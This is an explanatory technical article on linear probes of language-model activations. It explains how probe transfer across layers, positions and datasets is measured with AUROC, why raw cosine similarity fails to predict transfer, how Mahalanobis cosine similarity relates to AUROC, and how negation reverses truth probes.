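# Linear Probe Transfer Across Layers, Positions and Datasets as a Test of Whether a Concept Direction Is Stable

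## What a linear probe is and how its transfer is measured

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network, usually a language model, to test whether those activations carry information about some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or a film review is positive. Training finds a direction in activation space that separates the two classes, and interpretability researchers often treat that direction as the model's representation of the concept. This only makes sense if the direction is fairly stable, so that it still works at another layer, at another position in the text or on another dataset. Researchers usually check this either by measuring the angle between the directions of two separately trained probes or by testing one probe in a new setting without retraining it, and the two checks often give conflicting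 results.

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds one vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each vector and adds it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and most probes take as input its value at one token position after one layer. For example, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used vectors of 8,192 numbers from Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

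Each activation comes from a particular layer and token position, and researchers must choose both. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used layer 13 of LLaMA-13B and the full stop at the end of each statement. Ying and colleagues tried the last token, every token separately and the average over all tokens, and chose the average at layer 33. Because all layers add to the same vector, a probe trained at layer 13 can be applied at layer 20 without any conversion, but whether its output is meaningful there has to be tested.

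*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places without affecting it. By the time *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the field, researchers had applied the idea to a wide variety of language models and linguistic properties. Alain and Bengio trained a separate probe at every layer and found that the classes became easier to separate linearly with depth in their networks. Because each probe had its own weights, these results could not show whether the same direction separated the classes at every layer.

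### Three ways to fit a probe

A probe for two classes computes a score from an activation *h*:

score(*h*) = *w* · *h* + *b*

The probe direction is the weight vector *w*, which has one weight per activation entry. The probe assigns an activation to the positive class when the score is above zero, and *b* sets the threshold. There are three common ways to compute *w*.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability with an S-shaped function and searches for the *w* and *b* that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference-of-means direction requires no search because it is just the mean activation of the positive class minus that of the negative class, *w* = μ₊ − μ₋. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this difference for noise, giving *w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class,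 which measures how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

An example with two activation entries shows what the correction does. Suppose the class means are 2 units apart on the first entry and equal on the second. Both entries have a within-class standard deviation of 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. The difference-of-means direction is (1, 0), while the LDA direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second entry alone holds no information about the class, but subtracting some of it cancels part of the noise it shares with the first. The class means are 2 apart when projected onto either vector, but the within-class standard deviation is 1 along the first and 0.6 along the second. The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.78 (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite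 ones). Both directions are reasonable, since the first describes how the class means differ and the second best separates the classes.

Marks and Tegmark made the same point about logistic regression. If an unrelated feature's direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from that feature. They preferred the difference of means, which they called mass-mean probing, and proved that under mild assumptions its covariance-corrected version matches the logistic-regression direction on average. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) equates this corrected version with LDA.

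The three recipes can produce directions that differ much more on real activations than in the toy case. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave Llama-3.1-8B system instructions that contradicted the user's, and trained probes to predict which side the model would follow. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.022 between difference of means and LDA, 0.069 between difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between LDA and logistic regression. At their best layers, the probes reached balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81 for difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for LDA. However, a classifier that received only a description of the prompt, such as which instructions were in conflict and in what style, scored 0.80, so the difference-of-means probe may have detected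 little beyond these prompt features.

In other cases, different methods find similar directions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), on distinguishing reasoning from memorization, found an average cosine similarity of 0.85 between the difference-of-means and trained-probe directions, and both directions separated the classes almost perfectly.

Two probes fitted by the same method to the same kind of data can also disagree. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions on two halves of the same topics and compared them. For English text at the last token in the smaller model, agreement between the halves was 0.858 for difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression. If two logistic probes for the same concept, fitted to the same kind of data, agree only that well, a cosine of 0.5 between probes from two different datasets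 is little evidence that the datasets differ. The fitting method can also affect transfer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), logistic and difference-of-means probes scored about the same on most styles of medical text, but difference of means did better on one shifted style in all four models, by 0.07 on average.

### Scoring a transferred probe

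A probe's source is the layer, position or dataset that supplies its training data, and its target is the one where researchers test it without changing its weights, threshold or rescaling constants. For example, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, standardise each activation entry with the mean and spread of the source data, and use the same values to score the target.

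Accuracy, the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly, has two weaknesses as a measure of transfer. First, it can be high just because one class is much more common than the other. Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning, copied each into a second run where the model had to answer at once, and labelled the state by whether that run produced the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of states did so on average, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be about 83% accurate. Second, accuracy depends on the classification threshold. Activations in the target may all be shifted slightly relative to those in the source, which moves every score by the same amount and can lower accuracy even if the probe's direction still separates the classes.

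AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids both. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half, as in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026). Suppose three positives score 4, 3 and 1, and three negatives score 2, 0 and −1. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine positive–negative pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 2.5, the accuracy is 5/6. If every score rises by 5, as a shift between datasets might cause, all six examples are above the threshold and accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing, but the AUROC is still 0.89. Marks and Tegmark instead handled the shift by subtracting each dataset's own mean and dropping *b*. This lets them report accuracy, but it requires some (unlabelled) target data.

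An AUROC of 0.5 means the probe ranks the examples no better than chance. A score well below 0.5 means the probe still separates the classes but with the labels swapped, which is called reversed transfer. Flipping the signs in the example above gives an AUROC of 1/9, or 0.11, although the probe separates the classes exactly as well as before. Ying and colleagues found a case of about 0.28 when they trained a probe on statements that followed a prompt to play a dishonest person, where a true statement counted as the lie, and tested it on ordinary true and false statements. With its sign flipped, that probe would score about 0.72. Averaging such a result with a few good ones, or calling it a "failure to transfer", hides the fact that the direction still separates the classes.

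A reversed score (an AUROC below 0.5) can also arise by chance. When two classes lie far apart, almost any vector has some component along the gap between them, in one direction or the other. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a transferred probe with AUROCs of 0.22 and 0.18 at two layers. Both were significantly below 0.5 by the ordinary test, but they fell within the range that random directions produced on the same data. So it makes sense to compare a low score, like a high one, with the scores of random directions as well as with 0.5.

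### The transfer matrix

Researchers with several datasets usually train a probe on each, test every probe on all of them, and put the scores in a transfer matrix. The invented example below shows AUROCs for truth probes on three kinds of statement.

| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | Capitals | Chemistry | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Chemistry | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Sums | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

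In the first row, the capitals probe scores 0.97 on held-out capitals statements and 0.90 on chemistry, but is at chance on sums. The chemistry probe scores only 0.74 on capitals, lower than the 0.90 for transfer in the other direction. It scores 0.15 on sums, which means it ranks true sums below false ones most of the time. The sums probe is near chance on capitals, usually ranks true chemistry statements below false ones, and scores well only on sums.

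Each cell needs a comparison with the diagonal cell in its column, which holds the target-trained probe and shows what a linear probe can reach on the target. Without it, the 0.52 in the top right could mean that activations on sums hold no linear information about truth. The 0.93 below it rules that out, so the problem must lie with the capitals direction. Marks and Tegmark call the target-trained probe an oracle and treat it as an upper bound, but it is an estimate from limited data, and a transferred probe can beat it. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained sparse probes, which use only a selected set of neurons, on three question-answering datasets. The TriviaQA probe scored 0.721 on NQ-Open, where NQ-Open's own probe scored 0.702. The same experiment has a real example of lopsided transfer. The BioASQ probe was the best of the three on its own data, at 0.969, and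 the worst on the others, at 0.626 and 0.646.

Some papers express the comparison as a fraction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the gap between class means along the probe direction divided by the spread within a class, and reports the transferred probe's ratio as a share of the target-trained probe's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the margin over always guessing the more common class. Its Llama model kept 81% of that margin under transfer. The figure for its Gemma model was −54%, meaning that transferred probes did worse on average than always guessing the more common class.

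Mehrafarin and Konstas tested probes from 25 reasoning tasks on one another, which gives a matrix with 600 off-diagonal cells. For Llama 3.1 8B, 587 of them were above 0.5, but their mean was 0.66, compared with 0.84 on the diagonal, so reporting only one of these facts would be misleading. Papers also differ in layout. Mehrafarin and Konstas put the training task on the rows, as above, while Marks and Tegmark put the training set along the horizontal axis.

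### Cosine similarity and the four cases

For two probe directions *u* and *v*, cosine similarity is *u* · *v* divided by the product of their lengths. It doesn't depend on the probes' thresholds, and it weights every activation entry equally. A variant, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, accounts for how the target data vary. If the probes were trained on standardised activations, their weights need converting back to the original units before the cosine is computed. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a pair of datasets has one cosine but two transfer scores, one for each choice of training dataset.

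Whether a cosine is low depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in 8,192 dimensions averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.011, so a cosine of 0.3, though well below the maximum of 1, is about 27 standard deviations above that average. Whether an AUROC shows good transfer similarly depends on how well a probe trained on the target does. An AUROC of 0.70 is good transfer if that probe reaches 0.72 and poor transfer if it reaches 0.99.

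*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes cosine similarity, which measures whether two weight vectors point the same way, from transfer, which measures whether they give the same predictions on new data. Combining the two checks gives four cases, each with an intuitive conclusion.

| Cosine similarity | Transfer | The tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model has one direction for the concept, and both probes found it. |
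| High | Low | The direction is still there, so the test data or the threshold must be at fault. |
| Low | High | The model has several separate directions for the concept, or the transfer score is a fluke. |
| Low | Low | The source and the target involve two unrelated concepts. |

*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found high cosine similarity between probes within each benchmark and moderate similarity across benchmarks, and interpreted this as evidence of a shared direction that helps explain why the probes transfer so well. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives some theoretical support. It proves, for a simple setting with shapes in two colours, that a shape probe trained on one colour transfers to the other to the extent that the two difference-of-means directions align. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*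 (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between cosine similarity and transfer AUROC, though over only six transfer pairs.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on statements that are true or false by definition, and it scored 0.99 on empirical facts. They trained another on sycophantic answers, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and it scored 0.60 on the definitional statements. The ordinary cosine between the source and target probes was low in both cases. It was near zero for most pairs of datasets, and did not distinguish pairs where the probe transferred well from pairs where it transferred poorly.

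## Why the angle between two probes does not settle how well one transfers

A probe's AUROC on a target depends on how far apart the two classes' scores are and how much the scores vary within each class. The ordinary cosine between two probes depends on neither, so probes can transfer almost perfectly even when their cosine is near zero, as Ying and colleagues found. Some algebra shows when the angle predicts transfer and when it misleads.

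### From class separation to AUROC

Let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the vector between the two class means in the target data, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, averaged over the two classes. A probe with direction *w* gives the classes mean scores that differ by *w* · δ, and the variance of its scores within a class is *w*ᵀΣ*w* on average. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

SNR(*w*) = *w* · δ / √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*)

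Suppose the scores within each class follow a normal distribution. Draw one positive and one negative example at random and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The difference also follows a normal distribution, with mean *w* · δ and variance 2*w*ᵀΣ*w*, because the variances of the two classes add up. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ(SNR / √2)

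where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The offset *b* cancels in the subtraction.

An SNR of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, an SNR of 1 gives 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.983. An SNR of −1 gives 0.24, which is reversed transfer. The formula can also convert AUROC to SNR: the AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical truth corresponds to an SNR of about 3.3, and the sycophancy probe's 0.60 to about 0.36. Because AUROC flattens out near 1, a probe whose SNR drops from 5 to 3 loses 40% of its class separation while its AUROC falls only from 0.9998 to 0.983.

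This is a textbook result. Its assumption of normal scores is weaker than it may look, because the scores are weighted sums of thousands of activation entries and so tend towards a normal distribution even if the entries don't. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, checked this assumption on real probes. Skewness (lopsidedness, which is 0 for a normal distribution) was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases, and kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails) was within ±1 in 79%. Most of the heavy tails came from the sycophancy data.

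### The direction that separates the classes best

To find the *w* with the highest SNR, it helps to change coordinates so that the within-class noise has the same spread in every direction, a step known as whitening. In the new coordinates the gap between the class means becomes *q* = Σ^(−1/2)δ and the probe becomes *u* = Σ^(1/2)*w*. Every score stays the same. The SNR is now *u* · *q* divided by the length of *u*, which equals the length of *q* times the cosine of the angle between *u* and *q*. It is highest when *u* points along *q*, and converting back gives

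*w*\* = Σ⁻¹δ

This is the Fisher direction, which the LDA recipe computes. Its SNR is *z* = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the Fisher distance, and no linear probe can have a higher SNR on that target. In the earlier example with a gap of 2 and a noise correlation of 0.8, the difference of means has an SNR of 2 and the Fisher direction has an SNR of 3.33, so their AUROCs are 0.92 and 0.99.

By the same argument, any other probe's SNR is *z* times the cosine of the angle between the probe and the Fisher direction, measured in whitened coordinates. Transfer therefore depends on the angle to the target's best direction after each axis is scaled by the target's noise, whereas the usual cosine compares the raw weight vectors.

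### When the raw angle is enough

The two angles agree when the noise within each class has the same spread in every direction. Suppose activations have two entries, the class means differ by (3, 0), and the entries are uncorrelated within each class, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe is (1, 0), with an SNR of 3 and an AUROC of 0.983. Along a probe at an angle θ to it, the class means are 3 cos θ apart and the spread is still 1, so that probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation.

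A 30-degree rotation therefore keeps 87% of the separation and lowers the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.967. A 60-degree rotation keeps half and lowers it to about 0.86. At 90 degrees no separation is left and the AUROC is 0.5. At 120 degrees the classes are swapped and the AUROC is 0.14.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* derives this rule as a reference point. The transferred probes it tests on distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, while the angle predicted 82% to 86%. The result about coloured shapes in *How are linear representations learned?* is closely related. Its proof projects the class means of one colour onto the probe from the other colour, and the distance between the projected means grows with the cosine of the angle between the probes. That distance is the numerator of the SNR. AUROC also depends on the spread along the probe,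 which is unaffected by the angle only if the spread within each class is equal in all directions.

### Nearly opposite probes with the same AUROC

Suppose the gap between the class means is still (3, 0) and the first entry still has a standard deviation of 1, but the second entry has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) then point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8. Both probes place the class means 3 apart. The second entry adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 to their scores, which is negligible next to the 1 from the first entry. Both probes therefore have an AUROC of 0.983 and give almost identical scores to every example.

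The weights on the second entry make up most of each vector's length but hardly affect the scores, so the data hardly constrain them. Chance alone produces weights of about that size, with either sign, when one fits a Fisher direction to about a thousand examples of this kind. A penalty on large weights would shrink them.

Real activations have many such low-variance directions. In the data of Ying and colleagues, the effective number of dimensions is below 100 according to the main text and below 200 according to the appendix, out of 8,192. Suppose we add 100 entries to the toy activations, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, and two probes have weights of +3 or −3 on each of them, chosen by coin flips. The cosine between the two probes is then typically within 0.1 of zero, but both still have an AUROC of 0.979. Low-variance directions alone can therefore produce a low cosine with good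 transfer, so this combination doesn't show that the model has several separate directions for a concept.

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured how much the weight vectors of their reasoning-state probes varied with the training data. They fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and took the lowest cosine between any two of the five weight vectors. The median of these lowest cosines was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, even though any two fits shared most of their training data. For the difference between the class means, it was 0.99. They also computed each probe's activation pattern, the covariance of the activations times the weight vector, which describes how the activations change as the probe's score changes. The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the mean difference (median cosine 0.99), but the weight vector was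 far from both, and its cosine with the pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. So when two weight vectors differ, the classes may still differ in the same way in both datasets.

### Nearly identical probes with very different AUROCs

Two probes with a high cosine similarity can still transfer very differently. Take the probes (1, 0) and (1, 0.2), with the same gap of (3, 0) between class means. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees. If both entries of the activation have a standard deviation of 1, both probes have an AUROC of 0.98. Suppose the second entry has a standard deviation of 100 in the target. The probe (1, 0) gives that entry zero weight and still has an AUROC of 0.983. The probe (1, 0.2) picks up noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so its SNR falls to 0.15 and its AUROC to 0.54.

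The probe (1, 0.2) is the Fisher direction for a source where both entries have a standard deviation of 1 and their noise has a correlation of −0.2. The small weight on the second entry cancels some of the shared noise. This probe is the best one in the source, but it can still fail in the target even when the gap between the class means is exactly the same in both. Matching difference-of-means directions therefore don't guarantee that fitted probes transfer, and a low AUROC doesn't show that the concept has moved.

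In both examples, the cosine depends on the units chosen for one entry. In the example with the quiet entry, multiplying that entry by 100 and dividing its weights by 100 leaves every score unchanged, but the probes become (1, 0.03) and (1, −0.03), and their cosine rises from −0.8 to 0.998. In the example with the noisy entry, dividing that entry by 100 and multiplying its weights by 100 turns the probes into (1, 0) and (1, 20), and their cosine drops from 0.98 to 0.05, which is also the share of the separation that the second probe keeps. Because a change of units alters the ordinary cosine but not the AUROC, the cosine cannot determine the AUROC.

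The choice of units also affects the cosine in practice. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares the difference-of-means directions of a base model and its distilled successor. For one pair, the cosine on raw activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out, because a few entries with very large values dominated it. After every entry was divided by its standard deviation in the base model, the cosine stayed at about 0.82.

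### A shift that breaks accuracy and leaves AUROC alone

A shift in the target can ruin accuracy without changing the AUROC, as in the earlier example where all scores rise by 5, and the angle between probes cannot reveal it. The shift moves both class means by the same amount, so it does not change the SNR in the formula. For the probe (1, 0) on the round clouds, with the threshold halfway between the source means, a shift of 5 along the probe lowers accuracy from 93% to 50% while the AUROC stays at 0.983.

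A shift in a quiet entry can also lower a probe's accuracy without changing its AUROC. In the example with the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3), moving the target data by 1 along the second entry raises all of the first probe's scores by 3 and lowers all of the second probe's scores by 3. With thresholds halfway between the source means, the first probe then labels almost everything positive and the second labels almost everything negative. Each is about 53% accurate, but each still has an AUROC of 0.983.

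*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a similar result for harmful-request probes. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the training benchmark, caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores. The probes also ranked prompts less accurately when the safe prompts merely sounded harmful (AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84), so the shift in scores was not the only problem. Every probe still reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 when separating toxic prompts from ordinary instructions.

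### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

If the trouble with the ordinary cosine is that it ignores how the target data vary, the natural repair is to put that variation into the inner product. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity of two probe directions *u* and *v* is

MCS(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀ*Mv* / (√(*u*ᵀ*Mu*) √(*v*ᵀ*Mv*))

where *M* is the total covariance of the target activations, computed over both classes together. With the identity matrix in place of *M* this is the ordinary cosine. The measure is not new. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte trace it to work on face recognition in 2003.

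MCS measures whether two probes give the same predictions. It is the correlation between their scores across target examples, since *u*ᵀ*Mv* is the covariance of those scores. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8 but an MCS of 0.999. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 0.2) have an MCS of 0.09 in the target with the noisy second entry. MCS also depends on which dataset supplies *M*, so a pair of datasets has two values of MCS, one for each direction of transfer, while the ordinary cosine has only one value.

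The theorem of Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte gives the MCS between any probe and the target's Fisher direction when the two classes are equally common. For balanced classes the total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the means, *M* = Σ + δδᵀ/4. Multiplying *M* by the Fisher direction Σ⁻¹δ gives (1 + *z*²/4)δ, which points along δ. The top of the MCS formula is therefore proportional to *w* · δ, the same quantity as at the top of the SNR. On the bottom, *w*ᵀ*Mw* equals *w*ᵀΣ*w* times (1 + *s*²/4), where *s* is the SNR of the transferred probe. Putting these together gives

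MCS = (*s* / *z*) · √((1 + *z*²/4) / (1 + *s*²/4))

As the Fisher distance *z* grows, MCS approaches *s* / √(4 + *s*²). This limit is the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true labels, coded as 0 and 1, because a target probe with a very large *z* gives scores that are practically the labels.

AUROC and MCS are then both S-shaped functions of the same number, *s*, and both are steep around *s* = 0. Most of the curvature cancels when AUROC is plotted against MCS, so the plot is close to a straight line. It passes through 0.5 at an MCS of zero, where its slope is 1/√π, about 0.564.

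| SNR | AUROC | MCS (large *z*) | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.02 |

The cancellation isn't exact. The true curve runs slightly above the line in the middle and then flattens, since AUROC cannot go above 1. Most of the slopes fitted to real data were a little below 0.564, as expected if some points lie in the flat part.

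### How well it fits

In February 2026, before the theorem appeared, Ying and colleagues plotted the transfer AUROC of truth probes against their similarity to the target-trained probe. A linear fit on MCS explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, and a linear fit on the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The gap was smaller for ranks, with a squared rank correlation with AUROC of 0.95 for MCS and 0.75 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine's values are bunched near zero, but they still order the pairs to some extent.

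The later paper repeated the comparison across models, layers and subjects. It used ten datasets that contrast true statements with false ones or honest statements with deceptive ones, six for classifying gender, and eight for general language tasks such as sentiment and topic classification.

| Target data and model | R² with MCS | R² with ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama 3.3 70B, layer 33 | 0.980 | 0.441 |
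| Truth, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Truth, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Gender, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| General language tasks, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.936 | 0.057 |

At three other layers of the 70B model, R² on truth was 0.96 to 0.99 for MCS and about 0.42 to 0.63 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was close to useless on general language tasks.

The ordinary cosine in the first row is 0.44, but the February paper reports 0.56 for the same model, layer and subject. The February paper used five-fold cross-validation and the later one split each target dataset into halves, but neither paper explains the difference.

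In a robustness check, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte kept only the variance of each activation entry and dropped the correlations between entries. R² fell from 0.98 to 0.44 on truth and from 0.94 to 0.002 on general language tasks. Rescaling each entry would have been enough in the two-entry examples above, because their noise is uncorrelated in the target. It isn't enough on real activations, so the common practice of computing the ordinary cosine on standardised activations does not solve the problem.

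### Where the straight line breaks

The line depends on four conditions, one of which is the use of the total covariance. With the within-class covariance instead, MCS becomes exactly *s*/*z*, the share of the available separation that the probe keeps. This is the general form of the cos θ rule and is arguably easier to interpret, but it does not correspond to a fixed AUROC. For truth at layer 33, the measured Fisher distances ranged from 88 to 478 between datasets. A probe with an SNR of 3, and so an AUROC of 0.983, would keep 3.4% of the separation at the bottom of that range and 0.6% at the top. Switching to the within-class covariance lowered R² on the truth data from 0.98 to 0.83.

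The reference probe must also be close to the Fisher direction. Logistic regression is close enough for these datasets, and replacing it with LDA changed R² by less than 0.05. A difference-of-means reference is not close enough, and using one lowered R² to 0.79. In the example with a noise correlation of 0.8, the Fisher direction has an MCS of 0.82 with the difference of means (1, 0), which has an MCS of 1 with itself. The Fisher probe then looks worse than the difference-of-means probe, although its AUROC is 0.99 and the other's is 0.92. Mass-mean probes, which Marks and Tegmark prefer, are therefore unsuitable as the reference here.

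A third condition is that the classes lie far apart. An MCS of 1 means only that a probe does as well as the best one, and the best possible AUROC depends on the task. It is 0.76 when the Fisher distance is 1 and nearly 1.00 on an easy task. The line relating AUROC to MCS therefore differs between targets, with a slope near the centre of 0.25 for a Fisher distance of 1 and 0.40 for a distance of 2. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte simulated tasks with distances from 0.1 to 2. The points for each task lay close to a line, but a single line through the points for all tasks had an R² of only 0.67.

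The last condition is that the classes are about equally common. If a share π of the examples is positive, the 1/4 in the formula becomes π(1 − π), which is 25 times smaller at 1% positives. A probe with an SNR of 3 then still has an AUROC of 0.983, but its MCS on a well-separated task is about 0.29 instead of 0.83. In simulations with between 0.4% and 50% positives, R² for a single line was 0.84. Many monitoring probes look for rare events, and for them an MCS of 0.3 could mean excellent transfer.

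### What the measure adds

Computing MCS requires the covariance of the target data and a probe trained on labelled target examples. Anyone who has those examples can run the transferred probe on them and measure its AUROC directly, so the R² of 0.98 does not make MCS a useful method for forecasting transfer from geometry. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte list the need for labels among the limitations of their method.

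The theorem shows that, for a given target, MCS and AUROC are both functions of the transferred probe's SNR on that target, so neither has information about transfer that the other lacks. It also explains why the ordinary cosine fails, and shows that a probe transfers well when its scores agree with those of the target's own probe, regardless of how similar their weight vectors are. It does not explain why a source should produce a probe with a high SNR on one target and a low SNR on another.

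The Fisher distances are very large, ranging from 22 to 2,725 across all conditions and averaging above 100 in each. The paper uses this to argue that the slope is practically the same for every task, since *z* changes the slope by less than 0.5% once it exceeds 20. Taken at face value, a distance of 22 would mean that the classes never overlap. But an AUROC of 0.9999 corresponds to an SNR of only 5.3, and the paper's floor for target-trained probes, 0.95, corresponds to 2.3, so the AUROCs cannot confirm distances this large.

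The distances come from the training half of each target dataset. The largest datasets have about 4,000 examples and the smallest has 371, so a training half has at most about 2,000. The activation vectors have between 3,584 and 8,192 entries. With more entries than examples, there are directions along which every training example of a class has the same score, so the within-class spread is zero. Statisticians call this data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) points out that, for this reason, the ratio Fisher's method maximises is well defined only in low dimensions. When the spread in the denominator is zero, the ratio has no upper limit.

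When a sample has no within-class spread in some directions, the measured Fisher distance depends heavily on how one handles the missing spread. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte add 10⁻⁶ to the diagonal of the covariance before inverting it to compute the Fisher direction. If they did the same for the distances, a gap of only 0.3 between the class means along one such direction would give a Fisher distance of 300. The average Fisher distance for truth at layer 33 was 285.

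*Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models* (Kim, Ahn and Jung, 2022) studies whether new data pile up along the same direction as the training data. Training data pile up along some direction whenever there are more dimensions than examples, but new examples generally do not pile up along that direction. They can in the limit of very many dimensions, if the class means are far enough apart and no small set of directions dominates the variance. If a few directions do dominate, as they seem to in language models, new examples spread out along the direction that piles the training data, although other directions still separate them. New activations can therefore be widely separated, but distances computed on the training half are not evidence that they are.

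Computing the covariance on the target probe's training half probably doesn't threaten the good fits, but it changes what they mean. If the target probe separates that half almost perfectly, its scores there nearly equal the labels, so its MCS with a transferred probe is close to the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. The AUROC comes from the other half of the same dataset. An R² of 0.98 would then mostly show that a transferred probe performs similarly on both halves of a dataset, once MCS and AUROC are on scales that line up. If the covariance came from fresh examples, the target probe's scores would follow the labels less closely, and the slopes for different tasks could diverge as they did in the simulations with small distances.

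Predicting transfer independently would need a reference direction that doesn't come from target labels. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest finding one with an unsupervised method such as contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation consistently. If the MCS to such a direction predicted AUROC, one could tell from unlabelled target data alone whether a probe would work on that data. They leave this for future work.

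## Truth probes on simple statements, and why negation reverses them

A probe transfers badly when the gap between the target's class means lies at the wrong angle to the probe. We can't tell from the formulas when this will happen, but experiments on short factual statements show one case in detail. Adding the word "not" can be enough to take a truth probe from nearly perfect accuracy to worse than guessing.

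### Marks and Tegmark's transfer experiments

Marks and Tegmark wrote simple true and false statements about facts the models had very probably learned. The 2024 version of their paper uses Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The statements in each dataset share one topic and one template.

| Dataset | Form of the statements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of [city] is in [country]. | 1,496 |
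| Negated cities | The city of [city] is not in [country]. | 1,496 |
| Translations | The Spanish word [word] means [English word]. | 354 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word [word] does not mean [English word]. | 354 |
| Larger than | x is larger than y. | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | x is smaller than y. | 1,980 |
| Likely | Text with no factual claim, ending in a probable or an improbable token | 10,000 |

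They also tested their probes on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on three datasets from earlier work with more varied statements. In the cities data, each country appears about as often in false statements as in true ones, so the country alone does not reveal whether a statement is true.

The "likely" dataset is included because language models learn to predict the next token, so a truth probe might only measure how probable the text is. Truth and probability are hard to tell apart on some datasets. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the 70B model assigned to it was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France a higher probability than any other country, though completing the statement with "France" makes it false.

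Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search. They trained each probe on 80% of a source dataset and tested it on every other dataset in full. They applied the covariance correction to the difference-of-means probe only when testing it on the same dataset it was trained on, because the correction depends on the covariance of the data being classified.

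Probes transferred very well between some pairs of datasets. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together scored above 95% on Spanish translations with all three probing methods. Number comparisons and translations have no obvious common feature except that some statements of each kind are true.

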